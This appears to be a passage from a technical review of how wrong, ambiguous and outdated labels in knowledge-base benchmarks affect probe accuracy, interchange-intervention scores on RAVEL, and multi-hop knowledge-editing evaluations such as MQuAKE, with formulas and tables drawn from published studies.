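The neural network's extra flexibility therefore helped little on the real task but made memorization much easier. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random tags to 80.6% and its score on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help.

Testing on held-out entities keeps a probe from scoring higher by memorizing individual label errors. The probe can still score higher by learning a pattern the errors share, such as the surname rule, because the pattern also applies to people it has never seen.

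### Training labels and test labels

Errors in training labels change what a probe learns, while errors in test labels change only its measured accuracy. Random training errors are often fairly harmless. If 5% of European cities are labeled with a random wrong continent, "Europe" is still by far the most common label among cities with similar activations, and a probe with enough data will learn to predict it.

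RAVEL has only 3,552 cities, while Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe trained on one prompt per city can therefore almost always fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones, unless the researcher restricts it. Fitting the wrong labels makes the probe's predictions for new cities less accurate.

Researchers often test noise-resistant methods by replacing labels at random, which may make the problem look milder than it is. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared random errors with errors people had made. They used tweets in which 17 experts, and later crowd workers, had marked each word's part of speech. To create realistic errors, they replaced expert labels with conflicting labels from the crowd workers. They made versions with eight error rates from 0 to 20%, trained a language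 model on each and tested it on both faulty and clean labels.

With random errors, accuracy on the clean labels stayed high even when many training labels were wrong. With the more realistic human errors, accuracy on the clean labels fell steadily as the error rate rose, while accuracy on the faulty labels appeared to increase. Chong and colleagues attribute this to annotators' tendency to make mistakes on the same kinds of words, so the model learned the mistakes from the training set and was marked correct for repeating them on the test set.

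Anyone who randomly splits a knowledge-base benchmark into training and test sets has the same problem, but has no clean labels with which to detect the decline. The effect may differ in size for probes, because Chong and colleagues trained the whole language model rather than a small classifier on fixed activations.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, using detectors that decide whether a reference text supports a model's answer. Several annotators had checked each answer. The researchers flipped 15% of the annotators' labels at random in one version and replaced the labels with a language model's verdicts in another. The table gives the accuracy of five detectors when only the test labels changed, next to the accuracy that the formula above predicts for 15% random errors.

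| Detector | Human-checked labels | Random flips | Formula | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check between repeated answers | 75.7% | 57.8% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Language model as judge | 74.9% | 66.4% | 67.4% | not reported |
| The same judge, shown three examples | 73.8% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 60.5% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| The judge with an optimized prompt | 71.8% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 91.3% |

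For the three judges, the formula is off by at most about one point. It is less accurate for the other two detectors, probably because Chen and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize a different score, and that threshold could change with the labels.

The last column shows how much systematic errors can distort a comparison. About 25% of the language model's labels were wrong (although the paper gives 15% as the noise level for all its label sets), yet two of the judges scored about 20 points higher on them than on the human-checked labels. These judges used variants of the prompt that had produced the labels, so they presumably made many of the same mistakes. The judge with the optimized prompt had the lowest accuracy of the four on the human-checked labels but the second highest on the language model's labels.

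The results on training errors are less clear. Random flips left the fine-tuned Mistral model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.2%, while errors taken from annotators lowered it to between 68.4% and 69.8%. But random errors lowered F1, which combines missed and false detections, as much as annotator errors did. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between the two types in training, although they single out non-random errors as harmful in their introduction. The contrast Chong and colleagues found may therefore depend on the task.

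### Does correcting the labels change the ranking?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example selected for checking. In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images, or about 6%.

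In the study, correcting the labels across the full ImageNet test set left the order of 34 image classifiers largely unchanged. People often cite the study as evidence that label errors reverse rankings, but the reversal appeared only on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a different label. On these images, correcting the labels moved the large model NASNet from first place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first.

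Some reversal is unavoidable on such a subset, because a model that repeats the wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. The correction method may also have contributed. It used predictions from one model, ResNet-50, to flag the images and suggest new labels, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second.

Northcutt and colleagues then estimated how common such errors would have to be to affect a whole test set. They removed correctly labelled images at random to raise the share of mislabelled ones. At the original share of 2.9%, ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on the corrected labels. At about 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate on the corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. By analogy, errors in a few per cent of a benchmark's labels could change the ranking of probes with similar accuracy, but probably not of probes whose accuracies differ widely.

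Later work has found larger effects in some datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets for translating English into formal logic and found errors in about 42% of the examples. Language models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions. For TACRED, a relation extraction dataset, Bahrami and Yahyapour cite F1 improvements of 8.0% and 14.3% from two successive corrections. Land and Bikel cite Gema and colleagues (2025), who found enough errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, to change the ranking of language models.

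Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores answers for use in training, agreed with 78% of the labels their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but we can't tell which from the responses alone.

### One label for several valid answers

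A label that gives only one of several correct values can also lower measured accuracy. Suppose a share *v* of the entities has two valid values and the label records one of them at random. A probe that always predicts a valid value, but chooses independently of the label, will score 1 − *v*/2 on average. If *v* were 35%, the share of T-REx facts with several valid answers, this probe would score 82.5%. At 11%, the share in BEAR, it would score 94.5%.

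A probe can score higher if the labels follow a rule, because it can learn the rule. For example, if a dataset always lists the field of a laureate's first Nobel Prize, a probe may learn to choose "physics" for Marie Curie even if the activations represent her chemistry prize equally well. A low score for "chemistry" is then a result of the dataset's rule and is weak evidence about the model.

The usual type of classifier makes this worse because its probabilities have to add up to 100%. Every training example that labels Curie "physics" also trains the probe to lower the probability of "chemistry" for her. A separate yes-or-no probe for each field avoids this only if each person's list of fields is complete. If "chemistry" is missing from Curie's list, the chemistry probe is trained on her as an example of someone who did not win in chemistry.

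### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

Some researchers compare a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. If the probe does better, they may conclude that the model contains knowledge it does not express. Random label errors cannot create such a gap on average if the probe and the model choose from the same options and are scored against the same labels. They shrink a real gap by the same factor as they shrink the gap between two probes.

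Label errors that follow a pattern can create a false gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, because the probe can learn the pattern from its training data, while the model only answers questions. Suppose the results for probe A in the nationality example were the model's own answers. Probe B would score 4.5 points higher than the model, even though it is actually 4.5 points less accurate. Differences in scoring can also create a gap. If the probe chooses from a list of countries and the model answers freely, only the model can lose points for writing "USA".

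The most detailed comparison on Wikidata facts is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models about 1,700 questions each on people's spouses, the authors of works, the manufacturers of products and musicians' record labels. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the Wikidata answer if it was missing. They then formed every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. Knowledge of a fact was the share of pairs in which a scoring method placed the correct answer higher:

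$$K_q=\frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them got 3 of 8 pairs right, while a linear probe on its activations got all 8 right. On average, the probe scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best method based on output probabilities. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

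Gekhman and colleagues chose relations that normally have one clear answer and dropped questions for which the dataset listed more than one. They used a language model to judge whether each answer matched Wikidata's, checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand, and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate. However, this check did not test whether Wikidata's answers were true. The model rejected recorded answers of the wrong type, such as a spouse who was not a person, but it would have accepted the wrong person.

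Wrong values probably don't explain the 40% gap. If Wikidata lists the wrong author, the true author counts as an incorrect answer, and both the probe and the output probabilities lose points for ranking that person highly. The probe also had little chance to learn Wikidata's errors, because its training set included only questions where the model's preferred answer matched Wikidata. An error could enter this set only if the model repeated it.

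Another of the paper's findings is more vulnerable to wrong labels. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked Wikidata's answer above every incorrect one, although none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model practically never expresses, but they acknowledge that a single wrong label can change the result for a question. For example, if someone had a second spouse whom Wikidata doesn't list, the study would have marked a correct answer naming that spouse as wrong.

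A label can also be correct and still misrepresent what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for treating it as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained a probe with a third class, "neither", using statements about invented places as examples. In tests on 16 models, they found that common truth probes sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. Whether a probe does better than the model's output depends on the probe and on how knowledge is defined.

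Correcting a label can lower the measured accuracy of a probe that reads the model correctly. Suppose a model has learned Wikidata's wrong founding year for Makran Medical College, 2015, and repeats it in its answers. A probe that predicts 2015 has found what the model learned, but it is scored as wrong against the corrected label. To test whether a probe reads the model's beliefs, researchers need to compare its predictions with the model's answers as well as with the facts. They also need to know which version of the fact was in the training text. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes earlier research on the gap between internal knowledge and output for rarely checking this.

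No published study appears to have compared a probe's results before and after correcting Wikidata labels. Bahrami and Yahyapour noted in 2025 that the Wikidata dataset for relation extraction had not been corrected the way TACRED had. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports results before and after cleaning for classifiers that judge whether answers are true, but the cleaning removed examples with superficial clues to the right answer, not examples with wrong labels. When trained on the full dataset rather than the cleaned version, several classifiers did much worse on a set of deliberately misleading examples, getting fewer than half right.

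The closest precedent for the missing experiment is in word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing a word's meaning in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) kept each system's predictions fixed and scored them against three increasingly accurate sets of labels. The leading language models' scores rose with each correction. On the second set, the best of them reached 92.1%, compared with 86.1% for the best system trained on the task's own labelled examples. Repairing the training examples roughly halved this lead, so errors in the training labels seem to have lowered the trained system's score.

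A probe also learns from labelled examples, so researchers could test it in the same two steps, first re-scoring its old predictions on the corrected labels and then retraining it. They would also need to re-score the model's answers on those labels.

Until someone does this, the share of faulty labels at least puts an upper limit on how much a comparison can overstate the probe's lead over the model's output. A wrong label can cause a wrong probe answer to be scored as correct and a correct output to be scored as wrong, which shifts the gap by two points. On a fact with several valid answers, the shift is at most one point. If 4% of the labels were wrong and another 11% gave only one of several valid answers, the probe's lead could be up to 19 percentage points too large.

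## What do wrong labels do to intervention and editing results?

Random label errors lower an intervention's cause and isolation scores by roughly the share of wrong labels and rarely change how the methods rank. Tests of knowledge edits are more sensitive to errors because the answer to one question can depend on up to four facts. The most damaging fault that researchers have counted in such a test arose because edits written for one question changed the correct answers to others, and it did not come from Wikidata.

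### Which label each score uses

The cause score uses the source's label, and the isolation score uses the base's. If a researcher swaps the country feature from Tokyo (the source) into Paris (the base), the expected outputs are "Japan" for the country and "French" for the language.

Suppose the benchmark wrongly lists Tokyo under China. An intervention that makes the model answer "Japan" has worked, but it counts as a failure in every country trial with Tokyo as the source. A wrong language label for Paris causes failures in language trials with Paris as the base, even if the intervention changes nothing.

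Let *c* be the share of trials in which the output becomes the source's true value, *e* the share of wrong labels, and *m* the share of trials in which the output repeats a wrong label. The measured cause score then has the same form as a probe's measured accuracy:

$$\tilde c=c(1-e)+m\approx(1-e)\,c$$

The same reasoning applies to the isolation score. The Disentangle score *D* is the average of the two, so it shrinks by the same factor, and so does the gap between two methods:

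$$\tilde D_1-\tilde D_2\approx(1-e)(D_1-D_2)$$

This holds if errors are equally common for every attribute, if they are unrelated to whether the intervention succeeds, and if *m* is close to zero. The last assumption is safe for RAVEL's 158 countries but less so for its six continents. It fails for object texture, which is either "hard" or "soft", because any wrong answer from those two options will match a wrong label.

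### What this means for RAVEL's scores

Huang and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama 2 7B and a baseline that replaces the whole activation vector. The methods include distributed alignment search (DAS) and binary masking, which learns which neurons to overwrite. The multi-task versions also train on the labels of the other attributes, to keep those attributes unchanged. Principal component analysis (PCA) represents the activations using the directions in which they vary most. The table gives the published scores on entities absent from training, and the scores the formula implies if a random 5% of the labels were wrong.

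| Method | What it uses labels for | Published score | Implied true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Training, on all attributes | 60.1 | 63.3 |
| DAS | Training, on the target attribute | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| Multi-task masking | Training, on all attributes | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Masking | Training, on the target attribute | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| Adversarial probe | Training, on the target attribute | 48.8 | 51.4 |
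| Sparse autoencoder | Choosing features | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| Whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| PCA | Choosing features | 39.5 | 41.6 |

The errors would lower the score of multi-task DAS by 3.2 points, but its lead over DAS would shrink only from 3.8 to 3.6 points, and its lead over the sparse autoencoder from 12.1 to 11.5.

Nobody appears to have audited RAVEL's labels, but an error rate of 5% is probably a high estimate. For this test, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompts that Llama 2 7B answered best. On these, the model's answers differed from the labels in 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the entity type, and some of those differences must be the model's mistakes rather than errors in the labels.

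If the model always answers correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong, an intervention that does nothing would score 47.5 instead of 50. The sparse autoencoder's 48.6 would then be only about one point better than leaving the model alone.

How precisely these errors average out depends on the number of distinct entities, which can be far smaller than the number of trials. RAVEL's test on new cities has about 15,000 pairs of base and source. If a quarter of its 800 selected cities are in the test set, those pairs involve about 200 cities. At an error rate of 5%, ten of them would have a wrong country label on average, but the number could easily be five or fifteen, and each wrong label affects many pairs. Since all the methods are tested on the same cities, this variation mostly moves their scores up or down together.

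### Pairs whose labels wrongly differ or agree

Suppose a benchmark wrongly lists Lyon in Belgium. With Paris as the base and Lyon as the source, the country labels differ although both cities are in France. A perfect intervention would output "France", but it is counted as a failure because the label is "Belgium".

If the benchmark instead lists Geneva in France, Paris and Geneva have the same country label, although they are in different countries. An intervention that carries over Geneva's country changes the output from "France" to "Switzerland", which the benchmark counts as a failure. It counts an intervention that does nothing as a success, because the output is still "France".

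If an attribute has *K* equally common values and a fraction *e* of its labels are wrong, about 2*e*/*K* of random pairs have labels that differ when the true values match. About the same share have labels that match when the true values differ. At an error rate of 5%, each share is 1.7% for six continents and less than 0.1% for 158 countries. The real share for countries would be higher because many cities are in a few large countries.

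A researcher can leave out pairs with equal labels, since a successful intervention on such a pair looks the same as one that has no effect. This removes the Geneva pair, which a method can pass by doing nothing, but keeps the Lyon pair, which no sound method can pass. Removing the Geneva pair also loses a useful test, because Paris and Geneva really are in different countries.

### Methods that train on the labels

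The errors discussed so far affect every method alike, but their effects may differ if some methods learn from the labels and others hardly use them. If Tokyo is labelled "China", training DAS favours directions that produce "China". Masking has the same objective but can only choose among existing neurons.

With a sparse autoencoder or PCA, wrong labels can lead to a bad choice of features, but they can't change the features themselves.

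DAS also has a lot of capacity to fit label errors. Huang and colleagues let it use up to 2,048 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the larger settings usually gave the best scores. Multi-task DAS is also exposed to more labels. If each of a city's six labels had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 26% of cities would have at least one wrong label.

Random label errors in training should make DAS worse on new entities, so its published lead would be too small. Errors with a pattern could make the lead too large. For example, suppose a benchmark listed several American cities with Spanish names under the time zones of their Latin American namesakes. DAS could learn to carry over whatever the activations contain about Spanish names, and it would be marked correct when it repeated the mistake on new cities.

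No published experiment appears to have tested how label errors affect intervention methods by retraining them on corrected or deliberately corrupted labels. In RAVEL's results, multi-task DAS led the sparse autoencoder by 18.8 points when the entities had appeared in training and only the prompts were new, but by 11.5 points when the entities were new. Memorized label errors could contribute to this difference, but so could memorized correct labels, so the results don't settle the question. A researcher could separate the two by corrupting 5% of the training labels, retraining every method and scoring them all on the original test labels.

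### Errors add up along chains of facts

Errors in the knowledge base matter more when a test asks about the consequences of a knowledge edit than when it asks only for the new value, which can't be wrong because the researcher chose it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests consequences with chains of two to four Wikidata facts. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing, so the expected answer is "Beijing". The fact that connects the two edits, that Watt worked for the university, comes unchanged from Wikidata. If it were wrong, or if Watt had another employer, a correct chain of reasoning could end in a different city.

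If each fact has an independent chance of 0.96 of being right, which is the share that Wiland and colleagues confirmed in their sample from BEAR, all the facts in a chain are right with a probability of 0.92 for two facts, 0.88 for three and 0.85 for four. Edited facts are correct by definition, however, so for a chain of *n* facts with *t* edits the probability is:

$$P(\text{all links correct})=(1-e)^{\,n-t}$$

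In the 3,000-question version of MQuAKE that most studies use, 1,065 questions have no unedited link and only 224 have three. If 4% of the facts were wrong, about 4% of the questions would contain a wrong unedited link. If 15% of the facts were either wrong or had several valid values, about 14% of the questions would contain an unedited link with one of these problems.

MQuAKE's relations include employers, children and places of education, and a person often has more than one of each. Shared names can also cause errors. One of the printed examples gives the University of Geneva as the employer of Jacques Necker. This is probably true of the botanist Jacques Necker, not his famous uncle of the same name, who was Louis XVI's finance minister.

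These estimates are too high for GPT-J, the older open model that Zhong, Wu and colleagues mainly tested. The researchers kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall, so a wrong value could remain only if GPT-J repeated it.

The failures of editing methods compound in the same way, and published results show how far the assumption of independence holds. After fine-tuning, GPT-J gave the new value for 46.9% of the edits but recalled every fact in the chain for only 26.5% of the questions, close to the roughly 27% that independent failures would give. With ROME, a method that rewrites one layer of the model, the model gave the new value for 88.3% of the edits and recalled every fact in the chain for 84.6% of the questions. Independent failures would give 78%, so ROME's failures tended to occur in the same chains. Clustered label errors would also spoil fewer questions than the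 formula predicts.

Wrong labels can't explain MQuAKE's main result. After edits with MEMIT, which changes several layers, GPT-J recalled all the individual facts for 91.3% of the questions but answered only 7.0% of the questions that combine them, down from 40.5% before the edits.

Stricter scoring gives label errors more chances to affect the results. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer only if every intermediate step matches the recorded one. If a chain ends in a continent, a wrong city along the way may still lead to the right final label, but the answer fails this test. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports separate scores for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the question that combines them, which makes it easier to find where an answer went wrong.

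### Conflicting edits in MQuAKE

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found a much larger problem when they applied all the edits at once. For 998 of the 3,000 questions, an edit from another question made the expected answer wrong.

Two labels can each be correct for their own edits and still conflict when all the edits are applied together, even if every statement in Wikidata is true. One question about Helsinki involves an edit that makes the city's official language Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another question asks who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters. Its label is "Shakespeare", because an edit credits Finnish to William Shakespeare. With both edits in force, Helsinki's official language is Black Speech, so the right answer to the second question is "Tolkien".

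A fuller audit by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, a different team despite the shared surname, found several other faults:

| Fault | Example | Questions affected (of 3,000) | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit changes the answer to another edited question | Helsinki's official language | 998 with all edits in force | Many edits at once |
| An edit changes the answer to an unedited question | The actor Kamal Haasan becomes American, but a question about his country's continent still expects "Asia" | 2,013 with 100 questions edited | When unedited questions are part of the test |
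| All three wordings of a question leave out a link | A question about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer asks only about Mohler's religion | 672 | Always |
| Two edits contradict each other | Nintendo and Fiat both make the Ford Mustang | 3 | When both edits are in force |
| The question appears twice | None given | 4 | It counts double |

Conflicts between edited questions become more common as more edits are active at once. They affected 14 out of 100 edited questions, 265 out of 1,000 and 998 out of 3,000. There are no conflicts when only one question is edited at a time, so the 7.0% for MEMIT is unaffected.

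Zhong, Lu and colleagues report that up to 76% of the labels in one part of MQuAKE are corrupted. That figure applies only if the researcher also asks the unedited questions and expects the old answers. The original study asked only the edited questions.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues replaced the 3,000-question set in September 2024. The new version removes the conflicts between edited questions but still has 633 questions with missing information. Both versions remain in use. *CaKE* (2025) reports results on each, while *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes its test set only as the 3,000-item version. Scores from different papers may therefore be based on different labels.

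### Did correction change the ranking?

In the two published comparisons, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Wang and colleagues removed the 998 faulty questions and tested the same methods on the remaining 2,002. The table gives accuracy with all edits applied. IKE and ICE put the edits into the prompt. MeLLo keeps them in a separate memory and looks them up step by step. DeepEdit, the team's own method, searches for a chain of reasoning consistent with the edits.

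| Method | GPT-3.5, all 3,000 | GPT-3.5, 2,002 sound | text-davinci-003, all 3,000 | text-davinci-003, 2,002 sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 8.3% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| ICE | 8.5% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| MeLLo | 20.0% | 25.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| DeepEdit | 38.0% | 53.7% | 38.8% | 54.8% |

The only change in ranking was on text-davinci-003, where IKE and ICE, which had been 0.3 points apart, swapped places. The gaps between methods changed much more. On the same model, DeepEdit led MeLLo by 27.0 points on the sound questions but by only 13.2 on the full set. According to the formula, the lead would have been 18.0 points if a third of the labels had been wrong at random.

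The two accuracies also imply how often each method matched a faulty label:

$$\frac{3000\,s_{\text{all}}-2002\,s_{\text{sound}}}{998}$$

On text-davinci-003, MeLLo, the weaker method, scored 21% on the faulty questions, while DeepEdit scored 7%. These estimates are approximate because removing questions also removed their edits from the memory, which made lookups easier.

The Helsinki example suggests why. A method that misses the edit to the city's language still uses Finnish and answers "Shakespeare", which matches the label, while a method that applies every relevant edit answers "Tolkien", which doesn't. These errors therefore depend on how well a method works, but the formula for random errors assumes they don't.

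Some of the improvement on the sound questions comes from their shorter chains, which probably make them easier. The average chain has 3.0 facts in the full set and 2.7 in the reduced one, so the 998 removed questions averaged about 3.6.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues corrected the benchmark without removing questions. Their program hides the edits that conflict with each question from the method's memory, and they used a language model to rewrite the wordings. On Vicuna 7B with 1,000 questions edited, the corrections raised MeLLo's score from 14.4% to 14.6% and that of GWalk, the team's own method, from 36.1% to 57.4%. On questions about real changes in the world, MeLLo gained more than GWalk, whose lead narrowed from 15.6 to 10.5 points.

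They also corrected one fault at a time for GWalk on Llama 3.1 8B. With all 3,000 questions edited, it scored 39.6% before correction. Hiding the conflicts between edited questions raised this to 71.4%, while rewriting only the wordings raised it to 45.1%. The formula for random errors predicts 47.6% before correction, so the conflicts did more harm than random errors at the same rate would have.

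Hiding edits works only for methods that store them in a memory. A weight edit affects every question, so for methods that edit weights, the team selected 6,334 questions whose edits don't conflict. The rest of their benchmark covers more methods but gives only scores after correction. Several scores are below 1%, probably because the models failed to follow the prompt format. Both before-and-after comparisons come from teams testing their own methods, so an independent one would be useful.

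### Scoring against the model's own answers

A researcher can avoid many label errors by replacing the label with the answer that the unmodified model gives. Write *ŷ* for this answer. The cause score becomes:

$$\mathrm{Cause}_M(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(M,F,x,x')=\hat y_A(E')\,\big]$$

To get *ŷ* for Tokyo, the researcher puts "Tokyo" into the base prompt and runs the model without an intervention. The isolation score changes in the same way, so the output should remain the answer the model gave about Paris before the swap. Hernandez and colleagues use the same principle to study linear relations. They replace the model's computation from subject to value with a linear formula and count how often the formula's output matches the model's, a measure they call faithfulness.

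This addresses several faults at once. A false value in Wikidata no longer matters, and if the model answers "chemistry" for Marie Curie or writes "USA", that becomes the expected output. An ambiguous name causes less trouble because the model will probably interpret it the same way in both runs. The model's answers can also replace the labels when training DAS, which would remove knowledge-base errors from the features as well as the scores.

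The new scores don't measure whether the model's answers are correct. If the model answers that Lyon is in Belgium, a feature that encodes this error scores as well as one that encodes a fact. The scores are still suitable for studying how the model produces its answers, but they no longer support claims about knowledge.

An intervention that does nothing also gets a perfect cause score if the model answers "United States" for every obscure town. The researcher would have to drop pairs with identical answers, which might leave few pairs. Comparing models becomes harder too, because each model has its own set of expected answers.

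The unedited model's answers are most useful for evaluating knowledge edits on facts that should stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on CounterFact. The model scored 85.3% on neighbouring facts before editing and 80.9% after edits with MEMIT, so the edits lowered its score by 4.4 points. Assuming that the unedited model got every fact right would overstate the loss as 19 points.

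The consequences of an edit are harder to score this way, because the unedited model has never given the new answer. A researcher would have to build the expected chain from the model's own answers to each unedited link. MQuAKE's selection comes close to this for GPT-J but not for other models. Before editing, Vicuna 7B recalled all the facts in only 62.4% of the chains, so its low scores partly reflect how its recall differs from GPT-J's.

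Even for facts that should stay the same, researchers need to compare individual answers before and after editing. On questions whose answers no edit should change, GPT-3.5 scored 55.7% without editing and 55.5% with DeepEdit. These scores could mean that DeepEdit changed almost no answers, or that it made many correct answers wrong and corrected almost as many wrong ones.

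## What happens when the facts change after the labels are fixed?

How quickly labels become outdated depends mainly on the attribute. A birthplace stays the same, while a list of heads of government can be out of date within months. An interpretability test needs labels that match what the model could have learned from its training text, so updating them to the present day can create new errors.

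### Three dates that can disagree

The three dates are when the benchmark's maker copied the knowledge base, when the model's training text ends, and when the researcher runs the test. For part of MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. The United Kingdom's head of government changed from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak between those dates. Suppose a benchmark takes its labels from the 2021 copy, the model's training text ends in April 2023, and the researcher runs the test in August 2024.

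| Date | Event | Head of government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The benchmark's maker copies Wikidata | Boris Johnson |
| April 2023 | The model's training text ends | Rishi Sunak |
| August 2024 | A researcher runs the test | Keir Starmer |

The model answers "Sunak", which agrees with the latest text it has seen, but the answer is marked wrong because the label is "Johnson". Changing the label to "Starmer" would not help, because Starmer took office more than a year after the training text ends. To test whether the model recalls its training text, the label needs to be the value for April 2023.

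An outdated label can also make a successful interchange intervention count as a failure. If the UK is the source and France is the base, swapping in the UK's office-holder makes the model answer "Sunak", but the cause score counts only "Johnson" as correct. If the UK is the base and the researcher swaps in another country's capital, the isolation score counts a failure even when the model still answers "Sunak" for the office-holder.

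A probe that ranks candidate answers also loses a point if it puts Sunak first. But outdated labels can also raise a probe's score. The model's training text includes years of articles that describe Johnson as prime minister, so a probe trained on 2021 labels for many countries could learn to pick out the office-holders of that time. The probe would then score higher than the model's own answers, as with other errors that follow a pattern. Two of the relations in Gekhman and colleagues' study, spouses and record labels, can change.

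The formula for random label errors does not cover outdated labels, because the errors they cause depend on the model's age. A model whose training text ended in 2021 would answer "Johnson" and be marked correct. Outdated labels therefore distort comparisons between older and newer models more than comparisons between methods on a single model.

### Which attributes change?

*How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) contrasts a company's founders, who stay the same, with its board members, who change. If an editor last checked Tesla's board in 2010, the board has probably changed since. A footballer's team changes more often than his citizenship.

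If an attribute changes at a constant rate, on average once every *L* years, the share of labels that have changed after *t* years is:

$$s(t)=1-e^{-t/L}$$

Here *t* is the time between the date the knowledge base was copied and the date the training text ends, regardless of which came first. The table uses assumed values of *L* to show how quickly the attributes diverge.

| Attribute | Assumed time between changes | Changed after 2 years | Changed after 5 years |
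|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Never changes | 0% | 0% |
| Employer | 10 years | 18% | 39% |
| Head of government | 4 years | 39% | 71% |

Most of RAVEL's city attributes belong near the top of this table. Cities rarely change country and never change continent, and few change time zone in any given year. Drift is therefore a minor problem for RAVEL and for the benchmarks that reuse its city labels. It matters more for the Relations dataset, which includes companies' chief executives and headquarters.

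The recorded value of a fact can change even when the fact itself cannot. Editors correct birthplaces, add missing ones and reorganise categories. Zhong and colleagues found that most differences between their two copies came from such reorganisation. For example, the category of the *Encyclopédie* changed from "encyclopedia" to "written work". The researchers had to select six relations by hand to find changes in the world.

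### How much drift has anyone measured?

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurement, covering five question-answering benchmarks and eight language models. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. An automated search then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025.

For question *i*, let *y* be the benchmark's label, *ŷ* the model's answer and *y*\* the current answer. With *N* time-sensitive questions, the drift score is the share of labels that differ from the current answer:

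$$\mathrm{Drift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i\neq y_i^*]$$

The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and loses the point because the label is different:

$$\mathrm{Misleading}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i]$$

The alignment gap is the model's accuracy on the current answers minus its accuracy on the labels:

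$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*]-\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]\big)$$

In the example above, "Johnson" counts towards the drift score because Starmer is in office. But "Sunak" adds nothing to the misleading rate or the gap, since it matches neither the label nor the current answer. These measures suit a test of whether a model is up to date, but for interpretability they miss answers that were correct when the training text ended.

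The published figures cover only time-sensitive questions. Multiplying the drift score by the share of time-sensitive questions gives the share of the whole benchmark that is outdated.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of these | Outdated, of all questions | Highest misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
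| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.5% |

The 64% for BoolQ is hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the label on 73.3%, so it must have matched both on at least 51.1%. On those questions, the label should agree with the current answer. At most 48.9% of the labels can therefore be outdated, apart from judging errors. The figures for the other four benchmarks range from 24% to 37%.

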